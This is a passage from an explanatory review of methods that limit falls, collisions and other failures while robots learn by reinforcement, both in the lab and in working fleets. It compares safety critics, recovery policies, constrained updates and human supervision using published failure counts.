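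The best thresholds depend on the new environment, so the robot has to find them by trial. It starts with both at their most cautious setting, where only the protective policy acts. It reduces the lower threshold a little after each trial until one ends unsafely, then goes back one step. It then reduces the upper threshold in the same way until a second trial ends unsafely, so the search allows at most two unsafe trials.

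Yu and colleagues compared this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next thresholds. It had up to 20 trials per robot.

| Simulated robot | Reward, gradual search | Reward, Bayesian search | Unsafe trials, Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,701 | 2,093 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,402 | 1,537 | 9.2 |
| Walker2D | 1,656 | 1,947 | 9.3 |
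| Unitree A1 | 1,282 | 1,616 | 10.3 |

The Bayesian search earned 10% to 26% more reward, but it caused at least five more unsafe trials on every robot. When both methods were allowed the same number of unsafe trials, the gradual search did better. The extra falls might be acceptable for a sturdy robot but probably not for a humanoid.

The limit of two applies only to the search. The published algorithm keeps the thresholds from the trial with the highest reward, even if that trial ended unsafely, so a robot could keep falling after the search ends.

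### Predicting a failure before it happens

A safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one on an easy task and used it while the robot learned a harder one. The critic learns to satisfy this rule:

risk = 1 if the robot has already failed, and otherwise γ × the expected risk at the next step

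Here γ is again a discount factor. With the usual setting of γ = 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in six steps has a risk of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and one that is certain to happen in seven has a risk of about 0.08. The usual threshold was 0.1, so the critic would block an action that made a fall certain within six steps but not one that made it certain in seven. During learning, the policy proposes several actions and the robot discards those above the threshold. If all of them are above it, the robot takes the least risky one.

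Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on recent runs in which it was already blocking risky actions. A critic trained on all the data would rate careful steps as dangerous, because early in training even a careful step is often followed by a reckless one and a fall.

In one test, a simulated Minitaur had to speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. While learning, it fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often without it. Both versions started with a policy trained at the lower speed, so the difference came from the critic, not the transferred gait. This comparison is useful because most transfer experiments change the starting policy and the safeguards together.

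Caution also limited performance. When a simulated hand learned to turn a cube further than before, it dropped the cube least often with the critic, but the ordinary learner became better at the task.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of critic but added a separate recovery policy. If the critic rates the task policy's action as too risky, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. It has learned to lower the estimated risk and can ignore the task.

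Suppose the task policy proposes moving towards an obstacle and the recovery policy moves the arm away instead. If the robot records only the movement it made, the task policy never learns what its proposal led to and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with the result of the recovery, so the task policy learns that approaching the obstacle ends in a retreat that brings it no closer to its goal. Without this change, the robot rarely completed the task.

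They tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. The real robot had to bring its instrument within two millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. The main score was:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

On the real robot, *Recovery RL* did about three times as well on this score as the next best method. The score alone does not show whether a robot is safer, since 59 successes with five violations and 29 successes with two both give 10. The separate totals are more informative. Over three runs per method, the robot generally had more successes and fewer violations with *Recovery RL*.

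But the critic had learned from 6,000 recorded steps on the real robot, and in 649 of them the researchers deliberately caused a violation by steering the instrument into the nearest obstacle. If a deliberate touch did as much harm as an accidental one, this preparation could easily do more harm than it prevented. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that people can supervise such collisions and keep them controlled. That seems reasonable for a slow instrument and a plastic obstacle, but not for a falling humanoid. The same data might also serve several tasks, which would reduce the number of deliberate violations per task. In a simulated task where the robot had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

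In the same simulated task, the method did much worse without this preparation. Stopping further updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt performance less, so most of the benefit came from what the robot had learned about danger beforehand.

The remaining violations had different causes in simulation and on hardware. In the simulated block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of them, so better recovery movements would not have helped.

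### Limiting what the robot can try

A designer can also remove dangerous options before learning begins. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) look for actions that were consistently bad in earlier tasks and train a prior policy to avoid them, in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot arm has learned three tasks at the same table. Moving left was bad in one, probably because the goal was on the right. Moving down quickly near the table was bad in all three, so it is more likely to be dangerous in general. The prior would discourage only the fast downward movement.

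Karimpanal and colleagues report safer exploration in simple grid-like and continuous environments. But the prior can mislead a robot when an action that was bad in every earlier task is necessary in the next. If the delivery robot had carried only low loads, it would learn that braking gently always makes it hit a wall, and its prior would discourage gentle braking even when a tall load would tip over without it.

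In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Qisong Yang and colleagues train a guide policy for cases where the designer does not know the next task. A student policy learns partly by imitating the guide, whose influence fades as the student becomes reliable. Zubia and colleagues later added disturbances to this kind of guide policy.

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held and colleagues, 2017) limits the damage a robot arm can do with each mistake. The method starts with a low limit on the arm's motor torques and raises the limit as the arm learns, while keeping the expected damage below a fixed budget. In an invented example, a collision does damage equal to the torque limit, and the budget is 1 per trial. The limit can be at most 2 while the arm collides in half its trials, and can rise to 10 once it collides in only a tenth of them.

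Counting failures would miss most of this method's benefit. The arm might collide just as often as one without a torque limit, but the early collisions would be gentle. A drawback is that an arm limited to low torques cannot practise lifting anything heavy.

Isele's dissertation studies a self-driving car learning to cross intersections, where even a gentle collision is unacceptable. The car predicts where other vehicles will go, rules out actions that would bring it into conflict with them, and learns by trial and error among the remaining actions. For example, if crossing takes four seconds, the car may not go when another vehicle is predicted to arrive in three to five seconds. If the vehicle is predicted to arrive in seven to nine seconds, the car may choose whether to go.

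Knowledge of how vehicles move should still be useful at a new intersection where the car has to learn a different turn. But another driver may accelerate unexpectedly, and allowing a wider margin for errors in predicting other drivers makes the car wait longer.

### Safe movements learned in a crude simulator

*SLAC* reports the clearest failure counts from real hardware. In its experiments, a two-armed mobile robot learned to clean a whiteboard and clear rubbish from a table. A decoder turns each of 1,024 possible instructions into a five-second movement learned in simulation. The robot therefore makes 600 choices in 50 minutes, compared with 30,000 if it were controlled step by step.

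Hu and colleagues trained the decoder to produce a variety of movements without rewarding any particular task. They also subtracted a safety penalty:

penalty = 0.01 × ‖a‖² + 0.1 × ‖a − previous a‖² + 0.2 if there is a collision + 0.05 if the force is excessive

Here a is the list of motor commands, so the first two terms discourage large and abrupt movements. The simulated scenes contained only basic objects, such as a whiteboard or a table, and each scene took less than 20 minutes to build.

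The robot's first 60 instructions, about five minutes of motion, are still chosen at random, but each one produces a movement already trained in simulation to be smooth and avoid collisions. The early phase remains, but its actions are much less dangerous.

The table shows the safety violations during 50 minutes of learning on each task.

| Task on the real robot | SLAC | Learning from scratch | Fine-tuning with simulator data |
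|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a whiteboard | 1 | 8 | 34 |
| Clean it with an obstacle in front | 4 | 22 | 37 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | 5 | 45 | 130 |

SLAC caused one violation every 40 minutes on average, compared with one every four and a half minutes for learning from scratch. In trials afterwards, SLAC succeeded 33 times out of 40 and the robot that learned from scratch never succeeded, so SLAC's lower violation rate did not come from avoiding the tasks.

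Fine-tuning with simulator data caused nearly three times as many violations as learning from scratch, even though it used a full simulated version of each task. It succeeded more often, in nine of 40 trials. The extra violations probably occurred because the simulator's data led the robot to approach and press on things, while a robot moving at random spends more of its time in empty space. This explanation fits the warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about coherently pursuing a bad plan.

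SLAC's simulated scene did not include the obstacle, so the decoder was not trained to avoid it, and the robot had to learn on hardware to keep its distance. Four of the five violations happened in the task with the obstacle. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a robot is safest around the dangers its simulator included.

### Recovering while the policy changes

*SLowRL* strictly limits how the task policy can change. In each layer of a neural network, a table of weights W turns an input x into an output. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Daneshmand and colleagues freeze W and add a small correction:

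output = W x + B (A x)

With their preferred setting, rank 1, A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. Suppose A = (1, −1), B = (0.1, 0.2) and x = (3, 1). Then A x = 2, and the correction is (0.2, 0.4). Another input could change the correction's size or sign, but the second output would always change twice as much as the first. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, while its rank-1 correction has 512 numbers. B starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

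The recovery policy takes over when the robot tilts too far and returns it to a stable stance. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this policy in simulation from many starting positions, with varied masses, friction and pushes. They then fine-tuned policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations. The table gives their averages over four runs.

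| Method | Failures while learning to trot | Failures while learning to jump |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 14.25 | 69 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, with the recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

The recovery policy alone prevented about half the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping. Limiting the updates prevented nearly all the rest. The motor commands also changed more smoothly, which should reduce wear.

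These failures probably occurred in simulation. The paper does not say where the researchers counted them, but its learning curves for trotting come from moving a policy between two simulators, and its hardware results cover only jumping. In the hardware tests, reward rose from −19 to −7 in an hour with SLowRL and levelled off near −15 when all the weights could change. These results are evidence of faster learning on the real robot, but they do not show whether it fell less often.

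The paper's failure counts for jumping are also inconsistent. The text reports 27 failures for full fine-tuning with the recovery policy and none for SLowRL, but the table reports 17.5 and 2. SLowRL has fewer failures in both, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

Daneshmand and colleagues deliberately started with a fragile policy that large updates could easily disrupt. This makes differences between methods easier to measure, but it probably exaggerates how many failures SLowRL would prevent for an ordinary user. Even without SLowRL, a sturdier policy or the slower updates that As and colleagues use to counter the downward spiral might have led to far fewer failures.

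*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the task policy unchanged and adds a way to retreat. The task policy is a vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A risk predictor estimates the probability and timing of hazards to the robot, such as a collision or a jammed arm, and hazards to objects, such as a dropped cup. About once a second, another network, the decider, chooses whether to continue, save the current position as a safe one, or move the arm back to a saved position.

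Retreating helps because these policies choose their movements partly at random, so the robot may try a different approach the next time and avoid the hazard. In simulation, choosing again without moving back was much less effective. With one policy, the share of trials with a hazard to the robot fell from 20.8% to 16.6% when the robot chose again on the spot, and to 5.2% with SafeLoop.

The researchers then had real robot arms fold cloth, stack cups and put a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same. With only 25 trials per task, a few extra accidents could change that percentage noticeably. The researchers used the decider from simulation unchanged, but they had to train the risk predictor further on labelled images from the real robot.

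Lou and colleagues measured failures while the robot used a task policy that was not learning. Their result is still relevant to the early phase, because a learning robot also needs a way out of a bad movement. But retreating can't undo damage such as a broken cup, and an arm can move back along its path far more easily than a humanoid can reverse a fall.

### When the danger signal is wrong

Daneshmand and colleagues raise the main objection to learning about danger in a simulator, which is that the danger signal also has a sim-to-real gap. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the task policy will learn to lean too far into a turn, and the safety critic will learn that the lean is harmless. Because both errors have the same cause, the critic is likely to fail to flag the movements that the policy gets wrong.

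Their own tests support this concern. When they froze the ordinary critic after the move between simulators, the robot failed to learn a good gait because the critic still predicted rewards according to the old physics. Levy and colleagues found the opposite, but real data kept correcting their robots' model of movement, so the robots relied less on the critic. A safety critic used as an alarm needs accurate estimates, since a wrong one can let the robot fall.

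SLowRL uses a safe region that people define, such as a maximum tilt, instead of a learned alarm. An engineer can check a tilt limit without trusting a simulator. But the recovery policy still comes from simulation, so even when it is triggered correctly, it may take a step that slips on the real floor. A hand-written limit also covers only dangers that someone thought of. Daneshmand and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope to learn the safe region on hardware, because they found that learning it in simulation was often ineffective.

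Learning about danger on the real robot closes the gap between simulation and reality, but it requires real failures and doesn't guarantee reliable warnings. The surgical robot's critic learned from hundreds of real violations, yet it gave no warning before the ones that still occurred. *SafeLoop* is a compromise that needs real data only for the part that interprets images. Its decider receives a few risk estimates and the joint positions, which differ less between simulation and reality than camera images do.

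Hu and colleagues reply that a simulator can be wrong about details and still teach useful movements. If an instruction has a slightly different effect on the real robot, the task policy can learn to choose another. This may improve safety only after the bad movement has happened once. Their low failure count on hardware suggests that such movements were rare, at least for dangers that depend mostly on where things are. It is easy to simulate the edge of a table accurately, but much harder to simulate how a wet floor will affect a robot's footing.

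An imperfect alarm can still prevent many failures. In an invented example, a robot would fail 40 times while learning without protection. In simulation, the alarm detects 90% of these failures in time, and the recovery policy prevents 80% of those detected. Together they prevent 72% of all failures, leaving about 11. On the real robot, the alarm detects only 60%, so the same recovery policy prevents 48% of all failures, leaving about 21.

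That improvement can disappear if the designer relies on it to let the robot explore too boldly. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that a recovery policy lets the robot explore more aggressively and therefore learn faster. If bolder exploration doubled the number of dangerous moments to 80, the robot with the weaker alarm would fail about 42 times, slightly more than if it had kept its original caution and had no protection.

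## What fleets and working robots report

Robots that learn at work or in large groups rarely start from random actions. Their makers usually give them a policy that can already do part of the job, then use reinforcement learning to make it faster and more reliable. Reports on these robots cover far more hours than most laboratory trials, but they mostly describe how well a robot can do a task and give much less detail about what went wrong during learning.

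### A fleet that began with a script

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fleet from Google and Everyday Robots. Over two years, 23 mobile robots sorted waste at 30 stations in three office buildings by moving misplaced items into the right trays. The final training set held 9,527 hours of robot experience.

The team considered learning from scratch on hardware impractical because it could take too much data. They started with a hand-written script that located an object and tried to pick it up, which worked about 20% of the time. The robots learned from the script's attempts and from simulated practice, moving through 15 tasks that ranged from picking up any object to sorting. The final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects in test scenes modelled on the offices, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation. The 20% and 84% figures are for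 different tasks, so they don't show how much the robots improved at sorting.

Twenty robots made 540,000 practice attempts in "robot classrooms", rooms full of waste stations, while the robots in the offices made 32,500. The team relied on the classrooms because office waste arrived too slowly, but using them also kept most of the practice away from bystanders. In the offices, the robots cut misplaced waste by 53% by weight during a quiet period and by 39% during a busier one, when they met overflowing bins and objects too large to grasp.

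The team collected about a week of data, retrained the policy, and used recorded attempts to choose the best version before sending it to the fleet. Keeping the policy fixed between updates prevents a sudden change in behavior mid-shift, although a new version could still behave badly when it first runs on a robot.

### Demonstrations first, then practice

Most recent projects start from a vision-language-action model, the same kind of policy that *SafeLoop* monitors for hazards. Engineers usually take a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of people steering robots through many tasks. Such a robot does not have to discover by trial and error how to close its gripper around a cup, because people have already demonstrated skills like this. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, pretrained the model in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues,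 2025) on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

Imitation alone leaves the robot slow and prone to errors that build up over a long task. The company therefore adds reinforcement learning:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
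3. The training software compares the predictions before and after each movement. If the robot uses 10 steps and the predicted number remaining falls from 100 to 70, the movement has saved 20 steps. If the prediction rises to 110, the movement has cost 20.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with each movement marked "positive" or "negative" according to whether its score passes a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive. At work, the policy receives the instruction to act in the "positive" way.

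The policy learns from movements that a robot or person has already made, and it stays fixed while the robot collects the next batch of data. This should reduce the risk of the downward spiral that As and colleagues described, in which a policy shifts toward actions that its critic overestimates.

The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round of practice, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

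Halving the failure rate does not necessarily halve the number of accidents. An espresso attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or took longer than 200 seconds, and most of the remaining failures in box assembly were timeouts. A faster robot could therefore have a much better success rate and still hit things just as often.

### Ninety-six robots sharing a policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot, describes a much larger group of two-armed robots learning together. They learned five tasks, the longest being to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. The team trained the policy in three stages and tested it on two robots that had not contributed training data.

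| Stage of training | Success at packing phones | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 1.7% | 36.3% |
| Adding human corrections | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| Adding the fleet's own practice | 98.3% | 97.3% |

People helped most during the second stage, when the policy was still poor. In the successful phone-packing attempts recorded at that stage, a person was in control 58% of the time. The robots needed no corrections in the third stage, but by then they could pack a phone in about four out of five attempts.

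During the third stage, the policy imitated only successful attempts, and failures determined which parts of them to practise. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot. Each stretch of successful movement had a weight that set how often training used it. A search multiplied the old weight by 0.88 and added 1 for a full match. If two stretches both had a weight of 0.5, a full match would raise one to 1.44 while the other, unmatched, would fall to 0.44, so training would use the matched one about three times as often.

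A successful attempt can still include rough movements, and the policy may learn those too. One remedy is to count dangerous contact as failure. In the team's stool assembly tests, for example, an attempt failed if the robot poked the table.

Practice made the policy worse when the fleet was small. Success at packing phones started at 79.2% and fell to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. With sixteen robots it rose to 86.7%, but when the team removed the search for relevant moments, sixteen robots ended at 64.2%. The researchers suggest that small fleets had too few varied successes to learn from.

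The 96-robot run lasted one working day and produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen came from computing or network problems, nine from hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two from a robot not being ready. Hardware faults averaged one every 73 robot-hours. The paper does not say whether the robots' movements caused any of these faults, and some, such as a flat battery, could happen to any robot.

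Results also varied between robots. Two succeeded in most of their attempts during the run, while two others failed in most of theirs. The fleet's average hides this difference, which matters to anyone standing near a robot that usually fails.

### Practising only the weak parts

A long task fails if any of its parts fails. If three parts each work 95% of the time and a fourth works 40%, the whole task succeeds in about 34% of attempts. Raising the fourth part's success rate to 90% would raise the whole task's to 77%. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PARTS, a method that freezes the pretrained policy and trains small corrections only for the parts that keep failing.

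A Franka arm had to move a cable from one router to another. After 29 minutes of practice on the insertion, its success rate rose from 50% to 95%. On a two-armed robot sorting toy bricks, the corrections changed only how far the gripper opened, so a bad correction might drop a brick but could not swing the arm into the table. The share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes. The paper's overall figure for the two-armed robot, a rise from 32% to 61%, seems to average the brick score with the success rate on a harder task, inserting earbuds. If so, success with the earbuds rose from about 10% to 40%.

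Su and colleagues gave three rival methods the same starting policy and the same amount of robot time on the cable task. Two raised the success rate from 50% to 65% and 70%. The third, EXPO-FT, lowered it to 20%, and the robot sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had previously done reliably. EXPO-FT changes the pretrained network and normally uses human corrections, which this test left out. Each result comes from only 20 attempts, but the drop suggests that human corrections may prevent some failures that would otherwise appear in other reports.

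A robot can also choose what to practise. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a Franka arm eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model used its view of the table to identify which tasks were possible, and favored those with the lowest recent success rates. The arm learned small corrections to a frozen policy and used them only when its critic predicted an improvement. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%.

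Favouring tasks the robot is weak at can speed up learning but also makes failures more frequent. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 40% on another. The method gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot practises the harder one six times out of seven. It would then fail in about 53% of its attempts, compared with 35% if it practised both equally often. The extra failures matter little if they leave a cube in the wrong place, but the same rule would be risky for a humanoid practising on stairs.

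### People as the safety system

People label attempts, tidy the workspace, correct the robot's movements and stop it in an emergency, but studies rarely count all of these. The table shows the rates that can be calculated from the published numbers.

| Study | Recorded human help | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, box assembly | Corrections in 360 of 960 attempts per round | At least 2.25 corrected attempts per robot-hour, if attempts lasted no more than ten minutes |
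| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96-robot run | A success or failure label for each of 9,834 attempts, plus resets, but no corrections | 15 labels per robot-hour |
| Fang and colleagues, one run | 30 scene recoveries in 6 hours | 5 per hour |
| Su and colleagues | Resets when needed, but no corrections | No count |
| Herzog and colleagues | Labels and occasional reshuffling of objects | No count |

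The ten-minute figure for box assembly is the time limit from the tests, because the paper's main text does not give the length of the practice attempts. These rates come from different kinds of work, so a lower rate does not mean a robot is safer.

They also undercount failures. In the run that Fang and colleagues describe, the arm made 456 attempts, and at its average success rates more than 100 probably failed, but only 30 required someone to restore the scene. In 21 of these cases the arm had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. None of these categories describes a dangerous collision, but the researchers were counting interruptions to practice rather than hazards.

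Remote-control corrections can prevent an accident and teach the policy what to do instead. Amin and colleagues use them partly to show the robot how to avoid catastrophic failures. But an operator has to be watching and react in time. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and the operator takes half a second to respond, it travels 25 centimetres before the correction begins. An emergency stop button has the same delay, and it teaches the policy nothing unless the software records the stop as a failure.

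A fenced cell protects people even when nobody is watching, but the robot can still damage itself and anything else inside. Frequent manual resets also make a fence less useful. If the robot made 15 attempts an hour and a person reset the scene after each one, that person would have to enter the cell every four minutes, and the robot would have to stop each time.

Google's robots worked in a shared office where they could not be fenced off, so they relied on automatic limits. The software kept the gripper within a box above the waste trays and the base within a small area in front of them. It also stopped a planned movement before any part of the robot except the fingers would hit an object recorded in a map built from its depth sensors. If the force at the wrist exceeded seven newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object, all motion stopped. These limits work at any hour and with any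 policy, but the map can miss an object and the force limit acts only after contact.

Constant human attention becomes harder to provide as a fleet grows. On average, 65 of the 96 robots in the Chinese study were moving at any one time outside the lunch break, and the operators had to monitor safety while also labelling attempts and resetting scenes. Automatic monitors such as *SafeLoop* could do some of this monitoring.

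### Damage, injuries and missing comparisons

The main texts of these five studies give no count of injuries, broken objects or repairs caused by learning, but this does not show that the robots were safe. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for robot maintenance and repair, so some robots needed work, but do not say how much of this work was due to ordinary wear.

Even a confirmed record of no injuries would leave considerable uncertainty about the injury rate. If an event never occurs in N hours, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/N per hour, with 95% confidence. For the 660 robot-hours of the 96-robot run, that limit would be one injury every 220 hours. For Google's 9,527 hours, it would be one every 3,200 hours, or roughly one every 13 months for a robot running eight hours a day. The rule assumes that the risk stays constant, but a learning robot's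 risk changes with every new policy.

Published reports probably make learning look safer than it is, because a team that abandons a project after breaking several robots has little reason to publish.

The reports provide good evidence that random exploration has largely disappeared from this kind of work. Google's robots began with a script, and the four newer projects began with policies trained on demonstrations. Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as "largely greedy": the robots mostly do what already seems best and rely on some randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find anything new. Fang and colleagues assume that the robot starts with some skill at every task, so practice refines existing behavior. In both their method and PARTS, the learned correction starts at zero, so the robot initially follows its pretrained policy, apart from any exploration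 noise.

It is much harder to say how many accidents pretraining has prevented, because none of the five studies includes a robot that learned the same task from scratch under the same conditions. The studies combined pretraining with human help and hardware limits, so their effects can't be separated. In a hypothetical case, an untrained policy makes 100 dangerous movements. A supervisor stops 90 of them, and the other 10 cause accidents. A pretrained policy makes only 20 dangerous movements, but nobody supervises it and all 20 cause accidents. Accident counts alone would make the untrained policy look safer, even though it made five times as many dangerous movements.

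An untrained robot could hurt someone or spoil the product in an office or factory, so a company has good reasons not to run the missing comparison there. It could instead put a few inexpensive arms in a closed room, set the same force limits for every arm, and count the emergency stops with and without pretraining. Hu and colleagues have already made a similar comparison with their whiteboard-cleaning robot.
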